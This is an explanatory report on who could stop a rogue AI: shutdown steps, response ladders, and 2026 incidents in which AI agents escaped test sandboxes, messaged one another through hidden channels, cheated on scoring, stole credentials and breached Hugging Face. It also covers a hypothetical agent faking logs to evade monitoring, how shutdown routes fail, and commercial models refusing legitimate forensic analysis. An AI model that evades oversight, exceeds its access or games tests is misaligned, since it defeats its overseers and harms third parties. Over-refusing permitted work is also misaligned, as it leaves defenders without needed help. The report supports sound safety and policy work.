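# Which human capacities would matter for stopping a rogue AI

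## What does stopping a rogue AI involve?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), in the summer of 2026 agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stopping a rogue AI means finding the computers it runs on, deciding to act, and cutting it off from chips, electricity and networks.

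People disagree about who would have to stop a rogue AI. Those who write about AI takeover often ask how an AI could overcome the world's armies. On this view, soldiers are the last obstacle, because people with weapons and the will to use them can seize or destroy the machines the AI runs on.

The other view focuses on who could switch off the machines an AI runs on. These people are mostly civilians: engineers at the company that trained it, technicians in data centers, and staff at cloud companies and electric utilities. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), lists six escalating responses, none of which involves armed forces. An AI that got past these civilians, or acted too fast for them to stop it, might never have to face armed forces.

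### Loss of control

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Several later authors adopted this definition. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns because a misused or broken system still has an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

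The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a narrower definition than RAND's, reserving "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows it. Under that definition, an agent that its developer shuts down in an afternoon would not count. A US Senate bill of September 2025 uses a much wider definition. According to the summary in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), it includes an AI that deviates from established rules or works beyond its intended scope. RAND's definition suits a discussion of shutdown best because it leaves open whether anyone regains control.

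Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report a distinction that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio draws between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, whether intentionally or not. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising any real oversight. Gruetzemacher similarly divides the field into adversarial and accidental cases, and the difference matters a good deal for shutdown. In an accidental case, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, breaking the connection between them ends the trouble, and automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading may be enough. A rogue AI, in the sense relevant here, is adversarial and adapts to whatever its opponents try.

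One group can also lose control of an AI while another keeps it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that any statement about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A company may no longer be able to control its agent while a technician in the building where the agent runs can still turn off the server.

### What a running AI needs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called the weights, that does nothing until someone loads it into chips to create a running copy. That copy needs electricity for the chips, cooling to carry off their heat, and a network connection to have any effect outside the building.

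Cutting grid power stops the chips at once, although many sites have batteries and generators that take over. Without cooling, chips slow down and then shut themselves off, usually within minutes. A copy of the AI that loses its network connection keeps running but cannot reach anything outside its site. Deleting the stored weights does not stop a copy already loaded in the chips' memory, but it prevents that copy from restarting unless the file exists elsewhere.

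An AI would need more infrastructure to keep running for years than for days, because chips wear out. Gruetzemacher counts five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI would depend: data centers, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. He thinks it would need all five to function worldwide, but might survive in one region with only some of them. Factories and robots hardly matter in a shutdown that lasts hours or days.

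Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training means passing trillions of words through the model and repeatedly adjusting its weights, which developers do on tens of thousands of chips that must stay synchronized for weeks or months. A running copy only has to read the weights and compute the next piece of output. For example, a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. Five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, and a single eight-chip server has room for the model and some working space.

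Colgan and colleagues conclude that a dangerous system could run at many places that are too small to train one, and that these places are harder to spot than the big training centers. But a company that serves millions of customers fills whole data centers with running copies of its AI, and a rogue AI that did as much work would need about as much hardware. An AI running on a few servers would be easy to overlook, but only a few copies could run at a time. It could do far more with a hundred thousand chips, but their power draw alone would make them hard to hide.

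### Three situations

How hard a shutdown is depends first of all on whose machines the AI occupies.

In situation A the AI runs only on its developer's machines. The developer holds the weights, the activity logs and the administrator rights, and needs nobody's permission to act. But it can't stop a strong system by switching off one machine, because such systems run across many computers, as Axios notes. Companies are therefore trying out layers of tools that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents use. The "kill switch" that some American lawmakers proposed in 2026 would similarly require the AI company to disable or throttle a number of technical processes, and is not a physical switch, the broadcaster DW explained.

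In situation B the AI runs on identifiable machines that belong to another company. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, where companies rent space, power and cooling. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new login credentials for itself. It extracts payments that look like consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

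In situation C, copies run on many machines, in unknown places or in several countries. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it could escape (If Anyone Builds It). By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a rogue state's data center, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. The argument is about a hypothetical system and doesn't estimate how long such a move would take. Colgan and colleagues are more guarded, but they concede that some agents seem able to transfer quickly to almost any device. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order.

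One incident can pass through all three situations. An AI that starts on its developer's servers may reach a customer's machines and later machines nobody has a record of, so engineers who could have stopped it at first may be able to do very little a few days later.

### Six steps

Every shutdown, in any of the three situations, takes six steps:

- Notice: someone realizes that the AI is acting outside its operators' control.
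- Locate: someone finds out which machines it runs on.
- Decide: a person with the authority to do so chooses to stop it, and chooses what to switch off.
- Pass on the order: the decision reaches the people who can act on it, and they believe it.
- Carry it out: those people stop the copy, disconnect it or turn off its machines.
- Keep it from restarting: they remove its weights, its access and any other copies before anything comes back on.

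Gruetzemacher uses a shorter list, taken from ordinary computer security practice: detection, verification, containment, neutralization of the threat, and recovery. Locating the machines and passing on the order should be listed as separate steps, because a shutdown can fail at either one even if everyone involved agrees that the danger is real.

The cyber agent in the colocation center illustrates the steps. Suppose a hospital's security staff find an account that nobody there created, but only weeks late, because the firm that runs the agent was looking at false logs. Chin and colleagues list this among the ways control fails. The sensor still works, but its readings are late or distorted.

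The hospital knows only about a suspicious account. To locate the agent, investigators have to trace that account to the firm, the firm to the data center, and the data center's customer to a particular rack of servers. Each step depends on another company's records.

Someone must then decide whether to shut the AI down. The firm may sincerely deny that anything is wrong, the developer has no access to the machines, and the data center's owner has a contract to keep them running. The law gives little help. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would activate one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

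If the owner of the data center agrees to a shutdown, someone still has to reach the night shift, and the night shift has to verify that the caller is genuine. The only step that resembles pulling a plug comes last, when a technician walks to the rack and switches it off, which takes a few minutes.

The agent's credentials still work in hundreds of organizations, and no complete inventory of them exists. The firm probably has a backup of the software and may be eager to get its product running again. Gruetzemacher stresses eradication because people who lift containment before removing the threat are back where they began, and an adversarial AI may have left dormant copies on other devices. He accepts that eradication can wait for a while, provided the contained AI cannot operate freely and people deal with it before they restore normal service.

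In situation A, one company can take all six steps itself. In situation C, people have to complete the steps for every copy, and one missed copy may be enough to start the problem again.

### Destroying a capacity and delaying it

Military and cybersecurity writers often speak of "degrading" an opponent's capacity, which can mean either destroying it or delaying it. A destroyed capacity has to be rebuilt because the equipment is wrecked or the people are gone, while a delayed one is intact but unusable for some hours or days.

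Cyberattacks often cause only delays, because most of them affect software and data and leave the machinery intact. If an attacker locks the control-room screens at an electric utility, trained crews can still operate the substation switches by hand. Staff can restore their systems from backups or use telephones and vehicles instead. Some attacks make machinery damage itself, but they are rarer and harder to carry out.

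Delay alone can defeat a shutdown, though, because the steps come one after another and their times add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that after an AI slips out of control, people need six hours to notice, three to locate it, four to decide, one to pass on the order and one to carry it out. They finish after 15 hours, which is soon enough if the AI needs 24 hours to set up a copy elsewhere. But if an attack on communications keeps the people who must decide from reaching one another for ten hours, the shutdown comes an hour too late, even though the attack destroyed nothing.

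The delay helps the AI only if it uses the time for something lasting, such as moving to machines that nobody knows about. Otherwise it has to attack again, against people who now know what it is doing. Human countermeasures have the same weakness. Cutting a network connection delays a rogue AI, which is useful if someone uses the time to find the remaining copies.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

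Officials at the British foreign ministry once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In his written answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, he says little about why an AI would resist shutdown, noting only that a system will often do better at its task if nobody can turn it off. He instead names six properties that make any system, living or artificial, harder to unplug.

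Rapidity and imperceptibility make it harder for people to notice a rogue AI and decide to stop it. If a system gains power fast enough, people have no time to react, even if they have all the access they need. A system that gains power slowly can also go unchallenged if nobody notices its growth. Sourbut adds a case in which people recognize how powerful a system is but not that its goals are harmful, so they see no need to stop it.

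Robustness makes a system hard to locate and switch off, because people have to find and deal with every part of it. Much of this robustness is ordinary good engineering. Software companies design their services to keep running when some machines lose power, and they will keep building AI products that way. Sourbut thought that AI systems of his day could not yet arrange such redundancy for themselves, but that judgment is harder to rely on after the Hugging Face incident.

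He calls the next property dependence. Banks, telephone networks and power plants are hard to shut down because other valuable things depend on them, and because people whose livelihood or comfort is at stake will object. Defence covers whatever a system can use against those who try to disable it, from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal protection, and it can deter them without being used. Expansionism, meaning replication and growth, often leads to the other properties. It is also the main reason a system that people have stopped in one place turns up in another.

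Sourbut argues by analogy with pandemics, ant colonies and insurgencies, so his list of six properties helps in looking for obstacles but not in judging how large they are. He holds that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug. Being able to beat an army is only part of one property, defence, so if he is right, an AI might escape shutdown through any of the other five.

He is not very hopeful about remedies. He calls faster shutdown mechanisms for servers and data centers a "minor palliative", offers no remedy for robustness, and suspects that licensing and monitoring computing power would come too late once a self-replicating AI was at large. He expected dependence to cause trouble soonest, partly through people's emotional attachment to AI companions.

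Governments can also make society better able to withstand a shutdown. Gruetzemacher's containment measures range from isolating single systems to shutting down power and production across whole regions. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that food, medicine and electricity supplies can withstand it. Sourbut asks who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging, but largely leaves the question open.

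## Who can switch an AI off?

The people who could unplug a rogue AI work for many companies and public bodies. Colgan and colleagues, writing for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, arrange those in the United States on a six-rung ladder. The first rungs are fairly cheap and precise. Cutting the electricity supply comes last because it is the costliest and least precise response.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
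|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the AI and detect trouble | Developer, deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
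| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

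Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. Transit providers carry internet traffic between other companies' networks, and internet exchanges are sites where many networks connect to each other.

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a middle range of danger, in which a moderately capable system runs on identifiable machines and its developer cannot shut down the software. They reason that in a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles.

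### The colocation agent, rung by rung

Their example of this middle range is the cyber agent in the colocation data center. Monitoring fails because the firm sees only the false logs, and the developer probably has no logs of its own to check. Colgan and colleagues also report signs from tests that AI agents may be able to get around monitoring.

Someone could then try to revoke the agent's credentials. This fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing relationship, so they look like a legitimate customer's accounts. Each hospital or utility can close the accounts it finds on its own systems, but nobody can close them all.

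Shutting down the model fails because the developer has no access to the machines, yet much of the current work on kill switches concerns this method. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and the American proposal that DW described relies on the AI company to disable its own system. A law could instead require the firm running the agent to shut it down, but a firm that sees only false logs has no reason to act. Colgan and colleagues complain more generally that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision.

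The general reasons for failure in the table suggest what would happen at the remaining rungs. The data center's owner would have to shut down the facility, and it is the company best placed to act when the developer cannot. It controls the doors, power feeds and network cables that lead to the rack, so it needs no password or cooperation from the software. But a colocation company does not normally look inside its customers' machines, so it would probably learn about the agent only from an investigator or a victim.

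The owner might also refuse. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. This should be less of an obstacle for a colocation company, which would lose one tenant's rent, than for a developer, which could lose most of its business by withdrawing its main model. The colocation company might worry more about a lawsuit from the tenant than about the lost rent.

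The authorities could then try to have other companies cut the building off from the internet. Each transit provider controls only some of the lines, and the agent stays connected if the authorities miss one. They would also need the colocation company's help, so an owner who refuses to cooperate obstructs two steps at once.

Cutting the grid supply is weaker still, because data centers install backup power for outages. When a transmission line fault hit Ashburn, Virginia, in July 2026, data centers there switched to backup power and more than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). If the backup did run out, every other tenant in the building would lose power too. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) summarizes the white paper's finding that American electricity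 law also offers essentially no rapid way to order such a cut.

Colgan and colleagues therefore call the grid a weak backstop at best. If no company acts voluntarily, they expect a court order to be the most realistic way to get a shutdown. That order would still have to reach someone able to switch the AI off.

A shutdown route is a complete chain of people and equipment that can stop a given copy of an AI. There are two good routes for stopping the colocation agent, one through the data center's owner and one through the firm. The ladder lists the firm only under monitoring, but the firm could turn off its own servers if someone convinced it that its logs were false. Courts can put pressure on either company, but they don't add a third route.

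### When several rungs fail together

According to Colgan and colleagues, the rungs before grid disconnection can fail in four ways:

- The developer is unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act, because the system operates autonomously.
- The AI has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it.
- The people involved cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

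Yudkowsky and Soares claim on their book's website that AI companies have already shown themselves unwilling to act. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they explained each incident away, for instance by saying the AI was too incompetent to succeed. This is limited evidence of how companies would respond in a real emergency, since a company that dismisses a plan may still react to an actual escape. OpenAI did overhaul its response system after its agents compromised Hugging Face.

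Engineers like to have several independent ways of stopping a machine because they are unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four shutdown routes fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if a single deception has a one-in-twenty chance of defeating all four, the risk of total failure is at least one in twenty, however reliable each route is on its own.

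Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI would look for such a deception. It could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or compromise the computer systems that would carry out the order. They conclude that an adversarial system would try to cause all four failures at once, so the combination would not be just a run of bad luck.

The false logs in the colocation example are close to a common cause, a single fault or attack that disables several shutdown routes at once. The logs keep the firm from turning off its servers, and they would also mislead a data-center owner who asked the firm about a warning. Evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, such as a hospital's own records of who logged in, exposes the deception.

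### How much would people have to switch off?

Gruetzemacher starts from the infrastructure an AI depends on and asks how much of it people would have to shut down. He lists five dependencies, roughly in order of the damage a shutdown would do to everyone else: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. He then sorts responses into three classes by the severity of the incident, and responses to more severe incidents extend further down the list.

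In Class 0, people monitor the AI more closely, isolate particular systems or deploy another AI against it. These measures affect at most a single facility. In Class 1, governments coordinate internationally to close clusters of computers or whole cloud regions, break up or shut down networks, and recall or disable robots. In Class 2, they shut down electricity and production widely and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

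Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 response to affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for imminent human disempowerment and require approval from the highest political authority and extremely confident verification. He concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. He suggests that the people who control the infrastructure may need standing instructions to shut it down if officials cannot reach them, which would leave the decision to utility staff.

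The Brown ladder covers a small range compared with these classes. Gruetzemacher's mildest class, Class 0, extends up to the disruption of one data center, and his example is an incident that the developer can easily stop without outside help. Stopping the colocation agent does require outside help, but the agent occupies only one building. A case that Colgan and colleagues find very hard to handle under present law therefore falls at or just above Class 0.

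He also thinks it unlikely that people would have to restrict only two or three sites. An incident that outgrows one data center probably involves many coordinated copies, so the response would likely extend to large parts of the infrastructure.

For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher asks how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure. He describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a highly capable AI has just broken free but still depends on identifiable computers and has no backup elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues' ladder covers much the same period, since it excludes agents that can quickly set themselves up on other machines. Gruetzemacher contrasts this case with a swarm of less sophisticated agents spread over cloud servers and household devices, which people would struggle to eradicate completely. Class 1 measures might miss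 many of these agents, because they work only on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

Another AI is also a candidate for stopping a rogue one. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, has proposed a "hunter/killer" system that would find and destroy a rogue AI wherever it had spread. Gruetzemacher regards the idea as hypothetical and thinks the system would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunted. He would use it mainly to clean up after containment, because it could not immediately cut an AI off from its infrastructure.

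### An emergency list for governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, approaches the problem from the side of governments that might one day want to halt dangerous AI work. Three of its researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, include an appendix on emergency shutdown. They list four kinds of measure and describe the list as a first attempt:

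- Track down the hardware on which a rogue AI runs, for example through its internet address.
- Keep it from spreading and gathering resources. Cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms could check who their customers are, experts could look for security holes in advance, and publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with it.
- Prepare last-resort ways of shutting it down.
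- Build circuit breakers into the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread.

The second measure includes groups missing from the Brown ladder, such as banks and work platforms. They cannot stop a copy that is already running, but they may be able to stop the AI from paying for more computers or hiring people, which would give others time to find the machines.

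Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI as a last resort would be relatively straightforward technically if it were confined to data centers. They are not sure that anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers, and they list parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons as subjects for further research.

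Their preliminary ratings of technical readiness follow the same division. Controls at data centers, such as kill switches for chips, rate high, while monitoring or restricting consumer computers rates low. A high rating means only that no technological hurdle remains, not that any data center has installed such a switch.

Their optimism about data centers may be compatible with the Brown paper, despite the apparent conflict, because the two papers address different questions. Barnett and colleagues judge whether the machines can be turned off, and Colgan and colleagues ask whether anyone in the United States could lawfully have them turned off in time. Heatmap News describes the problem as primarily legal, with some technical complications. If both papers are right, a government that settled the question of authority beforehand would remove much of the difficulty of shutting down an AI in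 a known building.

All three works make computers in data centers the main target and leave cutting the power until last. Colgan and colleagues would disconnect one site while the grid around it keeps working. Gruetzemacher and the MIRI researchers instead consider a blackout over a wide area, because the AI runs in too many places for anyone to find them all. Such a blackout would quickly stop copies on household computers, which rarely have backup generators, while copies in well-equipped data centers would run the longest.

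### Who suffices alone?

The table below applies these arguments to three situations: an AI on its developer's machines (A), on another company's identifiable machines (B), and on many machines in unknown places or several countries (C). The entries are inferences from the three works' descriptions of each actor's powers, and none of the works contains this classification. "Alone" means the actor could stop every running copy without help if it knew about the danger and wanted to act. "With others" means its help is useful or necessary but not enough.

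| Actor | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alone | With others: knows the model but cannot reach the machines | With others: can help recognize copies |
| Deployer | Irrelevant | Alone | With others: can stop only its own copies |
| Cloud provider or data-center operator | Alone, if it houses all the machines | Alone, if it houses all the machines | With others: can act only at its own sites |
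| Network companies | With others: can isolate the AI but not stop it | With others: can isolate the AI but not stop it | With others: can slow its spread |
| Utilities and grid operators | With others: someone must also deal with backup power | With others: someone must also deal with backup power | With others: a wide blackout harms everyone |
| Courts and police | With others: matter if the company refuses | With others: matter if both companies refuse | With others: can act only in their own country |
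| Organizations the AI has broken into | With others: can close its accounts | With others: can close its accounts | With others: can close its accounts and clean their machines |
| Banks and work platforms | With others: can block its money and purchases | With others: can block its money and purchases | With others: can block its money and purchases |
| Armed forces | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | With others: might matter where a state refuses to cooperate |

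The developer's position changes completely between A and B, even if the AI never escapes. A company that sells its model for private deployment transfers the power to shut it down to its customers and the companies that host their servers, which may not have a monitoring team or an emergency plan.

"Alone" also overstates what the data center's owner can do in situation B. The owner can stop the copy, but the firm could restart it elsewhere from its backup. In situation C, nobody can switch the AI off alone.

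The row for the armed forces is the most debatable. Colgan and colleagues don't include soldiers on their ladder, partly because of the case they chose. They consider only domestic authority over the sites where the most advanced American models are in active use, and leave out international coordination, controls built into the model, and the general security of the grid. If an American data center ignored a court order, law enforcement would ordinarily carry it out. The ladder has no further step once the AI is using computers abroad.

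Gruetzemacher leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, though he says that dealing with an AI entrenched around the world would require either coordination between states or violations of their sovereignty. He also says a government could cause a Class 2 shutdown with nuclear weapons or with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. Barnett and colleagues include electromagnetic weapons among the last resorts that need more research. Both works discuss using these weapons to disable electronics or electricity supplies, and neither describes soldiers fighting an army on the AI's side.

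## Who stopped the AI agents that broke out in 2026?

In 2026, several AI companies found that their own agents had got into computer systems that were off limits. In the cases where the ending is known, either company staff stopped the agents or the tests ended on their own. No published account describes soldiers or police helping to stop an agent. The incidents offer some evidence of how people handle a shutdown, from noticing the problem to keeping the AI from restarting.

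### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, so agents looked for ways to cheat. Agents reached the internet on July 8. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

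Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not intended, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models.

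Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, software that uses language models to sort security alerts flagged the break-in earlier that week. The agents had broken in on Saturday, July 11, so the company took two to five days to notice. Its staff fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

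Hugging Face's staff needed AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events to understand what the agents had done. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an emergency.

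It is less clear who ended the attack. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agent Went Rogue* credits Hugging Face's security team. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action dates from the afternoon of July 13. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already fallen sharply on July 12, because many agents' runs had ended, including the main coordinators', and the remaining agents were finding little of use. Hugging Face's staff removed the agents' access, but the attack may have been fading anyway.

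They also had no control over the agents, which ran on OpenAI's machines. On July 19, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in OpenAI's tests took over part of the company's research infrastructure.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face's public notice. In the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, the company writes that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the contact on July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.)

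The alert that led responders to stop the agents came two days later, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these against the tool. If they had, one theft could have disabled several of the company's ways of noticing and stopping them.

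On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its attacker. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, so the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. Until then Hugging Face had only a suspicion, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that the agent's sophistication had pointed to a leading AI lab, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

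OpenAI took longer to stop everything than to stop the first runs. On July 20 it blocked the test from launching, cut back the research systems' network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of unreleased models that had driven most of the attack. On July 25 the company ended all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It also moved the weights into restricted storage and deleted the copies elsewhere. OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to the last shutdown, even though it had full records and needed nobody's permission.

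OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its findings, and the maker of the software that the agents had exploited worked on a fix. No government agency appears in either company's account of how the agents were stopped. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, Reuters asked US cyber agencies for comment, and they did not immediately reply.

### The alert that led to no shutdown

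OpenAI had a good chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, the same kind of monitoring raised an alert. Responders correctly linked the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal software server to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

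Of the six steps in a shutdown, people had noticed and located the agents but failed at the decision. The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the server and it failed late on July 4. Responders then discovered that agents had obtained administrator rights. They took the server offline, built a new one and removed the shared credentials. This closed one route but did not remove the agents' reason to look for others. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new way of exchanging messages.

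Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message channel and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the channel's significance in early July, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

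Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the dates of these alerts and decisions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, not its investigation or response.

### Shorter cases

In most of the other incidents, people found out long afterward. For example, an OpenAI agent reportedly got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and Australia is conducting a forensic investigation.

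Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had breached three organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces the tests back to April. Anthropic's staff found the breaches by searching 141,000 old test transcripts with the help of AI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

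Google had a similar incident in May while testing its Gemini model. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta all traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm, Irregular, made the mistake, and the model changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed this in August, after a news outlet reported it.

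One later incident was stopped faster. On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). By September 25 it had also announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

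| Incident | Who noticed | Who identified the source | Who stopped it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in OpenAI's research network, from June 26 | OpenAI's on-call staff, June 27 | The same staff | OpenAI took one server offline on July 5, then resumed the tests on July 7 | 8 days from alert to partial stop |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | OpenAI and Hugging Face together, July 20 | Hugging Face removed the agents' access; OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19 | 8 days from break-in to first stop, 9 to finding the source |
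| Medicare portal, June 18 | Apparently OpenAI, looking back | OpenAI | Unclear | 84 days until the government knew |
| Anthropic, three organizations, from April | Anthropic, from old transcripts | Anthropic | Apparently nobody; the tests ended | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case, January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | Apparently nobody; the test ended | About seven months |
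| Google's Gemini test, May | Unclear | Google | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | At most five days |

The table probably makes the companies look better than they were, since it contains only incidents that somebody found. Outsiders found several others. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Independent investigators then found ten more websites that the agents had used to leave messages for one another. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

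In September, OpenAI issued its first reports under a new disclosure policy, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In mid-November, California's attorney general sued the company over at least 80 incidents. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

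### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's changes deal with the kind of failure that occurred on June 27. It has expanded its use of monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

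This rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want a test to continue, who have to show that nothing is wrong. Because the responders had confirmed on June 27 that the activity was real, they could hardly have dismissed the alert as false, so the new rule would presumably have led to a pause.

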